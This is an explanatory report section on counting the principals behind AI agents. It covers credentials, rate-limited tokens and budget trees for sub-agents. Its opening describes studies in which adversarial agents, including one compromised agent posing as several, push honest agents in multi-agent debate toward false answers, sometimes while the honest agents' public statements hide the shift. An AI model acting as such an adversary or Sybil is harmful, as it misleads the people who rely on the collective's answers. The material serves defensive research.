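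### How a minority can sway a debate

In multi-agent debate, several AI models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The exchange is meant to correct mistakes, but it can also spread a false answer. Reid and colleagues cite research in which one persuasive adversary reduced a group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had groups of ten agents discuss factual questions for 16 rounds. In one example, the agents discuss who wrote the novel *The Kraken Wakes*. The correct answer is John Wyndham, but the attackers' answer is Muriel Spark. After each round, the researchers privately asked every honest agent for its answer. Across six models and three sets of questions, 0.6% of honest agents ended with the false answer without an attacker, 44.8% with one attacker, and 60.5% with three.

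The second and third attackers only repeated the first one's claim, so they added no evidence, but they still made the attack more effective, as Sybil identities would. A single attacker produced about three quarters of the effect, so limiting each principal to one agent would not prevent most of the harm.

If all ten agents voted after the discussion according to their private answers, the false answer would get about five votes on average with one attacker and seven with three. Before the discussion, almost no honest agent gave the false answer, so with three attackers it would have received little more than their three votes. Collecting answers before the agents talk therefore limits the influence of a minority, but it can't protect a system with one vote per agent from an attacker who registers more agents than everyone else combined.

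A transcript of the debate would show only part of the attackers' influence. With three attackers, honest agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Huang and colleagues recommend checking private answers during the debate, since about 80% of the eventual shift had happened by the fourth round. An operator can do this only with agents it can question privately. The researchers used an AI model to classify the answers and messages, and it may have missed some implicit endorsements.

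Adding honest agents helped little. A single honest agent facing one attacker ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time. In groups of nine honest agents and one attacker, the rate on the same questions was 39.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. *When collaboration fails* (2026) likewise reports that neither more agents nor more rounds reliably reduce an adversary's influence.

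In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues studied an agent that makes a final decision after hearing its peers' views. The agent's accuracy fell as the number of adversaries among its peers grew, and when those adversaries made longer arguments. An attacker may not need to register extra agents. In an experiment in *MAD-SPEAR* (Cui and Du, 2025), one compromised agent out of four posed as several, and accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 100% to 27%.

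### Agreement among honest agents

Agents can copy a peer's answer without seeing any argument for it. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) first asked agents to reconsider their answers alone. In 29% of the cases where an agent kept its answer after reconsidering alone, it switched to a peer's answer when shown only that answer. Some of these switches corrected mistakes, but a copied answer is not independent evidence, even when it is correct.

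Even if every agent is honest, debate can therefore make their agreement weaker evidence than if they had answered separately. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate among three agents added little accuracy over a majority vote on their first answers, but it consistently increased the share of questions on which all three agreed on a wrong answer.

Using different AI models can make agents' errors less similar. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of three agents on difficult maths problems. Three copies of Llama 3.1 finished with an accuracy of 42%. When an honest agent from another model family replaced one of them, the honest agents' accuracy rose to 71%. When the replacement was an adversary, the honest agents' accuracy fell to 22%.

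A new agent could raise accuracy by 29 percentage points if it is honest or lower it by 20 if it is an adversary. On these figures, an operator who doesn't know which it is improves expected accuracy by adding it if the chance that it is an adversary is below 59%. Nilayam and colleagues calculate much higher break-even points, but they use the share of changed answers that were wrong after the first exchange. That share was already 89% among the three Llama copies, so an adversary could hardly raise it.

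An honest agent from another model family also helped when an adversary was present. In groups of two honest Llama agents and one adversary, at least one honest agent abandoned a correct answer on 31% of the problems that both had initially solved. Replacing one honest Llama agent with the other model cut this to 6%. Some of the improvement may come from the other model being better at maths rather than from the difference between the models. The experiment had only one adversary, so it doesn't show how well a mixed group would resist a Sybil attack.

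### Keeping records of where evidence came from

A provenance record lists the documents, data and earlier reports that an agent used. If 32 reports all cite one memo, a system with accurate records can treat them as 32 readings of one source. Reid and colleagues similarly propose that a reputation system should disregard multiple endorsements once it can detect that they come from one principal. Provenance records extend this control to different principals who copy the same source.

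Knowing which reports share a source isn't enough to determine how much weight each report should get. In the memo experiment, the system had exact information about which reports shared a memo, but its confidence was still too high until the calculation accounted for the agents' similar mistakes.

Different sources may also share a common cause that the records omit. Two surveys can reach the same unrepresentative group, and the same heat can distort two sensors' readings. AI models add another hidden source, their training data. Two agents that read different documents may both fill a gap with something their shared model learned from one article. To avoid this, Bara used fictional companies that the model couldn't have learned about in training.

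Provenance records would have done little to settle the debates about *The Kraken Wakes*. The attackers cited no evidence, and the honest agents answered from what their model had learned in training, so an accurate record would have listed no outside document for either answer.

Participants also have a reason to falsify the records. If a system gives more weight to independent evidence, an agent that copied a report gains by hiding where the report came from. Digital signatures can prove who signed a record and that nobody has altered it since, but they can't prove that the record is complete or that the source it gives is true.

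Even honest participants may be unable to disclose their sources. A journalist might want to show that two reports came from different people without naming them. Bara suggests cryptographic proofs that two sets of sources don't overlap, but leaves their design to future work. He notes that nobody has yet found a complete set of rules under which participants never gain by lying about their sources.

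An attacker can create new sources instead of new agents. Suppose one person sets up ten websites with the same false story and sends a different agent to read each one. Every provenance record would be accurate, and the system would count ten sources. To discover the deception, the system would have to find out who runs the websites.

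## Credentials that tie an agent to a principal

A service can ask each agent for a credential before dealing with it, because finding out afterwards who runs ten websites or fifty accounts is slow and uncertain. A credential is a digitally signed statement about its holder, for example that a bank has checked the holder's passport. The issuer signs the statement with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature and detect later changes.

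### Backing, names and uniqueness

A credential can guarantee that some principal stands behind an agent, that someone can recover the principal's name, or that the principal has no second identity in the system. It may provide any of these guarantees without the others.

To enforce a per-person usage cap, a service needs uniqueness, meaning that each person can use only one credential with it. Suppose a search service gives each credential 100 free queries a day. The issuer checks passports, keeps the names in a sealed file, and signs as many credentials as a customer requests. A court could open the file to identify the holder of any credential, but the service can't tell which credentials belong to the same person, so a customer with 50 of them gets 5,000 free queries a day.

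Suppose the issuer signs only one credential per person and destroys its record of names. A service that allows 100 queries a day per credential can then hold a customer to that limit, however many agents the customer runs. If one of those agents takes $5,000 for goods that it never delivers, the service can block the credential, but the victim can't find out whom to sue. Liability requires a name but not a limit of one credential per person, because someone with 50 traceable credentials is liable for what happens under all of them.

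### Agent identifiers and authenticated delegation

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed that each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, carry an identifier. Anyone who deals with the instance could use the identifier to look up relevant information. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a way for organisations to authorise agents, describes these identifiers as links to accountable parties. The company that deploys the system is the natural issuer of the identifiers because it starts the instances.

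A principal with 1,000 chat sessions would have 1,000 identifiers by design, so a service can't count principals by counting identifiers unless it can also trace the identifiers to a common owner. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) treats that link as a separate component, called identity binding. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes identity binding, which establishes whom an agent acts for, from delegation, which limits the authority it receives.

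Under authenticated delegation, a service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has permitted the action. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes building this on the protocols behind "Sign in with Google" buttons. An identity provider vouches for the user's account, and the user authorises the agent. The agent then presents signed tokens that contain its identifier and a list of what it may do.

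A service can add up the requests of all agents linked to one account with an identity provider, but it counts a user with two accounts as two users. Linking agents to accounts is therefore only as resistant to Sybil identities as the provider's registration process, which may require just a phone number.

Payment companies also use signed delegation. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's authorisation in signed mandates tied to the contents of the purchase, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants authenticate agents. Such records can show that a customer agreed to buy a laptop, but a shop that offers one discounted laptop per customer must still find out whether two apparent customers are the same person.

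### Binding Agent ID

A signing key shows only that someone holds the key, so a thief can use it to run different code under the agent's name. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, try to prevent this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Their design has four steps:

1. An approved institution checks the user's identity and signs a credential. The user proves to a program on a blockchain that the credential is valid, without revealing a name, and receives a user identifier.
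2. The user registers each agent. The agent's identifier combines fingerprints of its code and settings with the user's identifier.
3. The user signs a permission for a task, with a scope and an expiry date.
4. The agent gives the service a proof that the registered code ran with the registered settings and that the operator's face matched a stored description.

The service learns the user's identifier but not their name. It can look up which agents the user has registered, and could apply one cap to all of them. The institution that checked the user's identity presumably knows the name, although Lin and colleagues don't describe a procedure for recovering it.

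They rely on the identity check to defend against Sybil identities, arguing that it adds cost and accountability to each registration. However, they describe no test of whether the same person has registered before, so someone who passes the check twice could obtain two user identifiers, each with its own fleet of agents.

The proof in the face check shows that two numerical descriptions of a face match, but not that a camera has just recorded one of them. The agent's settings file contains the stored description, so anyone who copies the file could submit that description as both the stored one and the new one.

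Generating proofs also takes time. On a computer with an Apple M1 chip, the face proof took 15 seconds, the settings proof took 31, and each step of the task took another 38 to 40. A service could check any of them in less than a tenth of a second. Each step added about 250 kilobytes to the proof, so a 100-step task would produce a proof of about 25 megabytes. This overhead may be acceptable for a large purchase, but hardly for a one-cent search.

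### Identifiers that anyone can create

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system without a central issuer. Owners and agents use decentralised identifiers, which anyone can derive from a new key. The owner signs a delegation credential that names the agent, the permitted action, and the start and end dates. In one example, Alice lets an agent make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. A service learns Alice's identifier, what she has permitted, and whether she has withdrawn the permission. It can also see a fingerprint of the agent's AI model, but unrelated agents running the same release share it.

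Ramil and colleagues' theorem "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance" proves that nobody can pass as a registered agent without that agent's private key. They acknowledge that it doesn't stop anyone from creating many valid agents. To prevent that, they rely on blockchain fees, which they expect to make mass registration prohibitively expensive. But this contradicts their threat model, in which they assume that attackers can register valid identifiers at negligible cost.

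Alice's signature prevents her from later denying that her key authorised the agent, but it doesn't necessarily reveal who she is or how to find her. Ramil and colleagues concede that if a pseudonymous owner's agent causes damage, the system can recover at most the collateral the owner locked up in advance.

### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential certifies that its holder is human and reveals nothing else about them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes that an issuer give each person at most one. For example, a state could offer one to everyone with a tax number, or another issuer could check people's irises. The method relies on AI being unable to appear in person as a human being or to forge a secure digital signature.

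The holder uses a different pseudonym with each service. A service sees the same pseudonym each time the holder returns, so it can enforce a cap or a ban. Two services can't tell that their pseudonyms belong to the same holder, and the issuer can't trace where the holder uses the credential.

A person can let an agent use the credential, which then shows that the agent has a human principal. Because each person can have only one credential, the principal can't multiply the agent's allowance. But even the issuer can't connect a pseudonym to a person, so the credential doesn't help a victim of fraud identify the person responsible.

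### World's AgentKit

World, an identity company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, applies this idea to agents. PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers* reports that World announced AgentKit, in combination with the x402 payment protocol, on 17 March 2026. Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for agents, explains that the operator first passes a one-time biometric check at one of World's scanning devices. The operator then registers the agent's wallet in AgentBook, a registry on World's blockchain.

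The search company Exa uses AgentKit to give each verified human 100 free requests a month. According to Exa's *World AgentKit*, when an agent asks for a search without paying, Exa replies with a challenge, which the agent signs with its wallet. Exa then looks up the wallet in AgentBook and finds an anonymous identifier for the human behind it. If that human has free requests left, Exa answers; otherwise, the agent must pay.

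An operator with 50 agents therefore gets 100 free searches a month instead of 5,000. Exa counts requests for page contents separately and allows 100 of those as well, for a total of 200 free requests. Exa is thus using principal accounting in a commercial service without learning the principal's name.

World also demonstrated AgentKit by offering 500 hats through people's agents, with a limit of one per verified human. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* reports that buyers in four countries claimed all 500 and that using extra agents did not get anyone a second hat. The demonstration shows that AgentKit can enforce a limit per person, but it is a weak test of security because few people would borrow an identity to get another hat.

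Adoption is a bigger difficulty. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that World had struggled to convince everyday users to sign up, even as it announced integrations with companies such as Zoom, Tinder and Shopify. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reported that World added agent verification to a set of tools for banks in October. A service that required the credential today would turn away most of its honest customers. Exa avoids this by using the credential only for free requests.

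### How one secret yields 100 unlinkable tokens

Exa can see that two requests come from the same human, even though it doesn't know who that is. A service can enforce the same kind of cap without learning even this much. The method below allows 100 requests a day:

1. The person's device chooses a random secret, *s*. The issuer checks that the person has no credential yet and signs *s* in sealed form, without seeing it.
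2. For each request, the device picks an unused number *i* from 1 to 100 and computes a tag:

   tag = *F*(*s*, service, date, *i*)

The function *F* always gives the same output for the same inputs, but its outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know *s*.
3. The device sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer has signed *s*, that the tag was computed from *s* for this service and date, and that *i* is between 1 and 100. The proof reveals neither *s* nor *i*.
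4. The service checks the proof and refuses if the tag is already in today's list. Otherwise, it answers and adds the tag to the list.

Each secret has only 100 valid tags a day, so the 101st request must repeat one. The service can't tell whether two different tags came from the same person. Each day's date produces a new set of tags, so the service can delete the previous day's list of used tags. With 1,000 users, the list never exceeds 100,000 tags.

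A principal's 50 agents depend on the same secret, so they share the 100 requests. If two agents use the same number, they produce the same tag and the service refuses one of the requests. The principal's device can prevent this by computing the tokens itself and giving each agent two, so the agents never need to hold the secret.

The mathematics limits requests per secret, while the issuer must ensure that each person has only one.

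Unlinkability also makes it harder to stop abuse. A service can reject the token used for a harmful request, but it can't recognise the sender's next token. A personhood credential's lasting pseudonym would let the service ban the sender, but it would also let the service link all the requests it receives from that person.

### Rate-limited credentials and credit tokens

Privacy Pass, an existing standard for anonymous tokens, doesn't provide a cap of this kind. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, a presentation to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, explains that a service that receives ten tokens can't tell whether they came from one client or ten. The client must also contact the issuer for every token.

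*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies ARC, a credential that a client can present a fixed number of times. Nobody can link the presentations to one another or to the moment of issue. Checking a credential requires the issuer's secret key ("keyed verification"), so ARC suits a company that issues credentials for its own service better than a government whose credentials thousands of services would accept.

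The IETF's Privacy Pass group adopted ARC on 22 October 2025. According to the IETF's record, a panel of cryptographers must approve the design before the group's final review. The latest revision, dated 2 March 2026, has expired, and the IETF lists the draft as a "Dead WG Document", meaning the working group has abandoned it. The group can still revive the draft, and the label doesn't imply a flaw in the cryptography. But a service that wants to use ARC now has no agreed standard to follow.

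Anonymous credit tokens let a service charge more credits for some requests than for others. Samuel Schlesinger and Jonathan Katz described them in a 2025 Internet-Draft, a working document that any engineer can submit to the IETF. A client with a token worth 100 credits might spend ten on a long query. The service marks the old token as spent and issues a new one worth 90, without learning the remaining balance or who holds it. Because each token can be used only once, 50 agents can't spend from the same one at the same time. The principal would have to obtain several smaller tokens or make the agents take turns.

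Each of these designs leaves the limit on extra identities to a different party:

| Design | Who issues the credential | What a service learns about the principal | What limits extra identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | The company that deploys the agent | A link to an accountable party | Nothing, since every instance has its own |
| Authenticated delegation | An identity provider and the user | The user's account | The provider's limits on accounts |
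| Binding Agent ID | An institution that checks identities, and the user | A user identifier and the list of its agents | The identity check, with no test for repeats |
| Decentralised identifiers | The owner | An identifier that the owner created | Registration fees |
| AgentKit | World | An anonymous identifier | The biometric check |
| Rate-limited tokens | Any issuer the service accepts | Only that the request is within the cap | The issuer's check |

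### Rented credentials and rival issuers

A limit of one credential per person doesn't stop people from renting theirs out. On the marketplace where AI agents hire humans, the median offer for account fraud was $13 per worker. Suppose renting a credential for a month costs $13, and each service gives its holder a free allowance worth $1. A renter who uses the credential at only one service loses $12, but using it at 20 yields a gain of $7. Because each service sees a different pseudonym, none can tell that the same credential is being used at the others.

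Uniqueness still makes a large attack harder. An attacker who wants 10,000 extra identities needs 10,000 people willing to lend their credentials, whereas a few thousand SIM cards might be enough to open 10,000 ordinary accounts. The lenders also give up their own allowances and risk a ban they can't escape by getting another credential. A face check at the time of use adds little protection, because a lender can cooperate with that too.

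A similar problem arises when a service accepts credentials from several issuers that don't compare their records. One person can get a credential from each issuer, so with five issuers and a cap of 100 requests per credential, that person can make 500 requests. Cutting the cap to 20 would limit them to 100, but it would again penalise honest people who hold only one credential.

Adler and colleagues accept that one person can hold several credentials in exchange for a choice of issuers, since the total per person stays limited. That trade is reasonable for most query caps, because a factor of five is far better than no limit, but it is poor for a vote, which a few duplicates can decide. The limit also assumes that every issuer is careful. If one of the five sells credentials to anyone who pays, the other four can't restore the cap.

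### A company with 10,000 employees

If each of a company's 10,000 employees registers an agent with Exa, they get a million free searches a month between them, while an individual with 10,000 agents gets only 100. The service counts humans correctly in both cases, but the employees' agents all act for one principal, the company. As in the dispute over Baidu's submissions to ImageNet, the operator must decide whether the cap applies to people or to organisations.

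Adler and colleagues reserve personhood credentials for human beings, so a company can't hold one. A business register could instead issue one credential per company. But if each credential allowed 100 searches, a company's 10,000 employees would have to share 100, while a competitor could set up ten shell companies and get 1,000. An allowance proportional to staff numbers would be fairer, but someone would have to verify the numbers. Charging large customers for each request is simpler, because they then gain nothing by splitting into several companies.

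*Provable Authority* describes a design in which an organisation keeps one record of the employees and agents who may act on its behalf. A service can use the record to confirm that an agent acts for the organisation, but not to discover that two organisations have the same owner.

### Stolen and lost keys

In Binding Agent ID, a thief who steals only an agent's key can't run different code under that agent's identity, because the proof would fail. Losing the owner's key is more dangerous, because registration depends on the owner's signature. A thief with that key could apparently register a new agent with the thief's own code and face description, and the service would attribute that agent's actions to the owner.

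Ramil and colleagues limit the damage by delaying large transactions. In their example, a trade above $10,000 must wait about 13 minutes, and revoking permission takes about four minutes to become final. Alice therefore has about nine minutes to stop a suspicious trade. A thief could avoid the delay by splitting a $50,000 trade into five trades of $10,000.

Withdrawing one authorisation may not end an agent's access if it has others. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a scheme in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent authorisation remains valid. This lets one department keep using the agent when another stops, but after a theft someone must find and cancel every authorisation.

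With unlinkable tokens, a thief who copies the secret competes with the owner for the same 100 tags a day. The owner may notice when the service refuses a tag the owner hasn't used, but the service can't tell which of them is the thief. The owner could reveal the secret so that the service can calculate the remaining tags and block them. But if the service had kept its old lists, it could also identify the owner's past requests.

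Replacing lost credentials creates another opportunity for Sybil attacks. If an issuer signs a new secret whenever someone reports a loss, a person who falsely reports four losses ends up with five working credentials. The issuer must cancel the old credential or make it expire soon. With monthly expiry, a false report gives the person at most a month of double allowance, but every user has to renew each month.

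### People without papers

A credential based on tax numbers or passports excludes anyone who has neither, such as some refugees and homeless people. Adler and colleagues suggest that other issuers could rely on biometrics or on confirmation from the applicant's acquaintances. A biometric check needs no documents, but the applicant must be able to reach a scanner and willing to use it. Confirmation by acquaintances brings back the problem of forged social ties. People who qualify with more than one issuer can also collect multiple credentials, so a service that accepts more issuers to include more people must tolerate more duplicates.

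The exclusion is more serious when there is no other way to get access. At Exa, an agent without a credential can still pay for each search, so its owner loses only the free allowance. If a public consultation or a benefits office accepted only credentialed agents, the same person would lose access altogether.

### Privacy

Critics of identity checks fear that tying online activity to verified people would end anonymity. A dissident may be safe only while nobody can connect their posts to their legal identity, and a database created to stop bots could later help a government find its opponents. Adler and colleagues cite a Chinese proposal for a national system that would link online activity to legal identities, and they include threats to free expression and the power of issuers among the risks any design must manage.

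They reply that refusing such credentials may lead to less privacy. As AI agents become harder to distinguish from people, services that can't count their users may demand identity documents from everyone. A credential that reveals only that its holder is a person would let these services enforce a per-person cap without learning anyone's name. The token method shows that this is technically possible, so the objection doesn't apply to every credential.

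Some current designs make it possible to link a person's agents to one another. AgentBook, a shared registry, gives all of a person's registered wallets the same anonymous identifier, which any service that uses AgentKit can look up. x402 payments from those wallets are also public. A shop that learns a customer's name and address from a delivery could therefore connect that name to the customer's other registered agents and their payments. World's underlying identity system can avoid this because it derives a separate code for each combination of user, service and action, according to World's technical documentation. AgentBook gives up that protection so that services can recognise an agent's wallet.

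Even if tokens are perfectly unlinkable, a service may still link requests by their internet address, subject or timing. If only three people use the service on a given night, each request came from one of those three.

Cryptography also can't stop an issuer from refusing someone a credential or cancelling it, and the issuer gains power over people as more services require one. Adler and colleagues therefore recommend identifying services that could accept a personhood credential in place of identity documents. Users of those services would reveal less than they do now. But if a website currently asks for nothing, requiring even an anonymous credential would reduce its users' privacy.

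## Charging sub-agents' costs to the principal that started them

A service that knows who the principal is must still decide which costs to charge to it. An agent can start sub-agents, which can start more, so if each agent has its own budget, the principal's total budget grows with the number of agents. Operating systems had the same problem decades ago with processes, the running programs that share a computer's processor. If ten processes get equal shares of processor time and nine of them belong to one user, that user gets 90% of it.

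### Fair shares for users

Kay and Lauder (1988), in *A Fair Share Scheduler*, describe a teaching computer used by about 1,000 students and 100 staff, where the standard Unix scheduler, the program that decides which process runs next, gave more of the machine to anyone who started more processes. Their replacement, called Share, divides the machine among users. Each user has a number of shares and a usage score, which rises as the user consumes resources and decays with a half-life of three days.

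Share always runs the process with the lowest priority number. While a process runs, its number rises in proportion to

usage × active processes / shares²,

and while it waits, the number falls again. Suppose two users have equal shares and equal usage, but one runs nine processes and the other runs one. Share pushes each of the nine back nine times as far, so each runs about a ninth as often, and both users get about half the machine. Dividing by the square of the shares makes a user's speed proportional to shares²/usage. Since usage grows with speed, a user with twice the shares ends up working about twice as fast.

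A later version of Share divides the machine among organisations first and then among each organisation's users. An organisation can still get less than it is entitled to when some of its users are idle. In one example, two organisations are each entitled to half the machine, but the only busy user in one of them has a personal share of 5%. Share corrects this by charging that user less until the organisation gets close to its half.

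Share slows heavy users down but never cuts them off, whereas a fixed budget can lock everyone out of an idle machine. Slowing users down suits a computer that is already paid for, but AI agents usually buy each call from a provider, so a hard spending limit makes more sense for them.

Klamann reports in *Opportunity Scheduling* that users at Los Alamos National Laboratory found a fair-share system frustrating and unreasonably complex. Share also identifies users by account, so a student with two accounts would get two shares.

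### Resource containers

A process can also be too large a unit. One web server process may handle requests from thousands of customers, and part of a single request may run in a separate helper process. *Resource Containers* (Banga, Druschel and Mogul, 1999) uses "resource principal" to mean whatever a system divides its resources among. It need not be a person or organisation and can be a single request. The paper's system gives each activity a container and charges that container for all the activity's work, whichever process does it. A container can have child containers, which together must stay within the parent's limit.

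In an experiment by Banga and colleagues, four requests for generated pages each started a helper process that needed about two seconds of processor time. The web server was left with 40% of the processor and delivered ordinary pages at 44% of its maximum rate. Correcting an error in how the system charged for network traffic made this worse, because the system divided time equally among processes and the server then got no more than each helper. When the researchers put all the helpers in one parent container limited to 30% of the processor, the rate for ordinary pages stayed almost constant as the number of helpers rose from one to five.

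### Fairness between people instead of data flows

Computer networks have a similar weakness. Under a common standard of fairness, every flow (a transfer of data between two programs) gets the same speed on a congested line. If 20 flows share a line of 100 megabits per second and 19 belong to one person, that person gets 95 megabits per second. Briscoe (2007), in *Flow Rate Fairness*, compares this to calling food rations fair because all the boxes are the same size, however many boxes each person gets. Someone can also get more data through by keeping a flow open longer, because the standard divides the line equally at each moment, regardless of past use.

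Briscoe proposes to count the congestion that each person or company causes, over time and across all its flows. Suppose two users send 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a line that carries 450. A tenth of the data doesn't fit, so in half a second the users cause 10 and 15 kilobits of congestion. If the second user divides the same traffic among 30 flows, that user's total is still 15 kilobits.

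Wroclawski (2007), in *why fair sharing?*, quotes Sergey Gorinsky, who also wanted to tie fairness to the humans behind the traffic but thought this would require a very different network. Briscoe thinks small additions would be enough, because each customer already connects through an internet provider that can keep a running total. Antonov (2007), in *why fair sharing?*, broadly agrees with Briscoe but objects that providers maximise profit, so a rule based only on costs ignores economics. That objection concerns how large each customer's allowance should be, and gives no reason to enlarge it when the customer opens more flows.

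### A budget for a tree of agents

AI models differ greatly in how often they start sub-agents. In tests reported in *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started sub-agents in 89% of runs and averaged 4.9 per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 started them in 12–13%. If each agent had its own spending cap, how much a principal could spend would therefore depend on the model it chose.

The usual remedy is to give the whole task one budget and make every sub-agent draw on it:

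1. **Set a root budget.** The principal sets a limit for the task, and software that the agents cannot alter records it. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), limits can only get tighter as work passes down the chain.
2. **Reserve before starting a sub-agent.** The system subtracts the sub-agent's budget from its parent's balance. *L3M* (2026) refuses a request that exceeds what the parent has left.
3. **Spend.** The system checks the sub-agent's balance before each paid call and deducts the cost.
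4. **Return the remainder.** When the sub-agent finishes, its unspent money goes back to its parent.

The system must return only the unspent part of a sub-agent's loan to its parent. If it returned the full amount each time, a parent with $100 could lend $40 to each of ten sub-agents in succession, and together they could spend $400.

At every moment, an agent with budget *B* must satisfy

*s* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … ≤ *B*,

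where *s* is its own spending and each *b* is the budget of one sub-agent, or the amount it actually used if it has finished. Limiting the sub-agents' budgets alone isn't enough. An agent that gives away its entire $100 and then spends $10 itself brings the total to $110.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this rule limits spending across the whole tree. An agent without sub-agents can't spend more than its own budget. If every sub-agent and its descendants stay within their budgets, their parent's branch spends at most *s* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + …, which is no more than *B*. Applying this argument from the bottom of the tree up shows that total spending can't exceed the root budget. Retries after failed attempts draw on the same budget.

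The budget arithmetic needs care. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for agents, accepted negative budgets, so a parent with $100 could give a sub-agent −$50 and end up with $150. The developers fixed this in the next version.

### A three-level example

Suppose a company gives a coordinating agent $100 to prepare a market report. The coordinator starts a researcher and an analyst. The researcher starts two searchers, and the analyst starts a programmer.

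| Agent | Budget received | Given to sub-agents | Spent by the agent itself | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | $100 | $70 | $20 | $27 |
| Researcher | $40 | $25 | $9 | $9 |
| First searcher | $15 | $0 | $12 | $3 |
| Second searcher | $10 | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Analyst | $30 | $20 | $8 | $8 |
| Programmer | $20 | $0 | $14 | $6 |

The last column includes money returned by sub-agents. The researcher keeps $15 of its $40 and spends $9 of that, which leaves $6. The first searcher returns $3, so the researcher returns $9 to the coordinator. The six agents spend $73 in total, and the company gets $27 back. The agents can't spend more than $100 in total, however they divide the work.

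If each agent instead received a fresh budget of $100, the same six could spend $600. If each of the five sub-agents then started five more, there would be 31 agents with a total of $3,100. Without a limit on new agents, total spending would be unlimited. The effect is the same as when a Sybil attacker multiplies a flat cap, although no agent has to pretend to be independent.

A root budget limits only one tree, so a principal who starts three tasks gets three budgets unless the system also counts that principal's trees together. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, makes the human principal the root of the tree. A company could put itself at the root, with departments below it and tasks below those, as the later version of Share does with organisations and users.

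A system can also charge each cost to the agent that incurs it and all that agent's ancestors, as *Agent libOS* (2026) does. When the first searcher spends $1, the system adds $1 to the totals of the searcher, the researcher and the coordinator. The system could then allow the researcher and the analyst up to $60 each and still stop them when their combined spending reaches $100. Less money would go unused, but if the researcher spent its full $60, the analyst would have at most $40 left.

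### Calls whose cost is unknown in advance

Providers typically charge for an AI model's answer by its length in tokens, which are small units of text, so the exact cost is known only afterwards. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) tested budgets on 50 research tasks with three agents each. The budgets always added up correctly, but one agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000, and the system stopped it only after it had exceeded the limit.

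Reserving the maximum cost before each call prevents this, but it ties up money the call may not use. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) found that a cautious estimate reserved a median of 2.5 times the actual cost and an average of 6.2 times. Counting tokens more exactly brought the reservation close to the true cost but delayed each call by about one to two seconds. In one test with a limit of 5 cents, the system completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the rest after spending only 4.04 cents. Each call had reserved about 5.6 times its eventual cost, so the remaining budget could not cover another reservation.

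Even a cautious reservation can be too small for models that reason before they answer, because providers bill for the hidden reasoning and the usual limit on an answer's length may not cover it. Khan therefore recommends using the provider's controls on reasoning as the main limit for these models.

Strict budgets may also reduce the quality of the work. In another experiment by Ye and Tan, agents with a token budget and at most three rounds of revision used 90% fewer tokens than agents with no token budget and up to six rounds. The agents with a budget solved 52.9% of the programming problems, compared with 60.0% for those without one. The difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

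### Simultaneous spending

Sub-agents that share a spending limit can exceed it if they each check the balance before the others record their costs. Khan tested this with three sub-agents that shared a limit of 60 units, each unit worth a thousandth of a cent. A call cost 23 units. In all 30 trials, all three sub-agents checked the balance before any of them recorded its cost, so together they spent 69 units. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the error happens but not how common it is.

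The system can prevent overspending by letting only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve money, or by dividing the budget before the sub-agents start. Both methods worked in every trial, but they allowed different amounts of work. Each call had to reserve 31 units. With a shared balance of 60, the first sub-agent could proceed and the other two could not. When Khan divided the 60 units equally, each sub-agent had 20, so none could start. When he divided 100 units, each had 33 and all three finished.

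Khan also collected 63 reports of agents that exceeded their budgets, from 21 software projects between 2023 and 2026. The largest loss was about $2,150. Khan found the reports by searching for cost problems, so they don't show what share of deployments overspend. Ye and Tan describe a more expensive case, in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000.

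### Lost replies and disconnected agents

A budget can be overspent even if every allocation is correct. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a principal authorises two payments, and workers A and B may each make one. B makes its payment. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The controlling program treats A as failed and returns A's allowance to the parent, which lets B make another payment. A's original payment then goes through, for a total of three.

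Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep the money reserved until reliable evidence shows whether the payment happened. If none arrives, the system writes it off. The principal may lose the use of part of its budget, but a late payment can't push spending over the limit. *Agent libOS* similarly charges the maximum when it can't determine what a call cost.

When two groups of agents lose contact with each other, both may spend the same last dollar and exceed their shared budget. Zhu and Wang prove that each group can safely keep spending only money set aside for it in advance. One group may then run out while the other has money to spare. Their guarantees also require every payment to pass through a trusted gateway, and they tested the design only on a small prototype.

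Signed delegation doesn't solve these problems by itself, because some system must still keep the running balance. For example, two sub-agents can each hold a valid signed permission to spend up to $50 when only $50 remains.

### Agents identified by their place in the workflow

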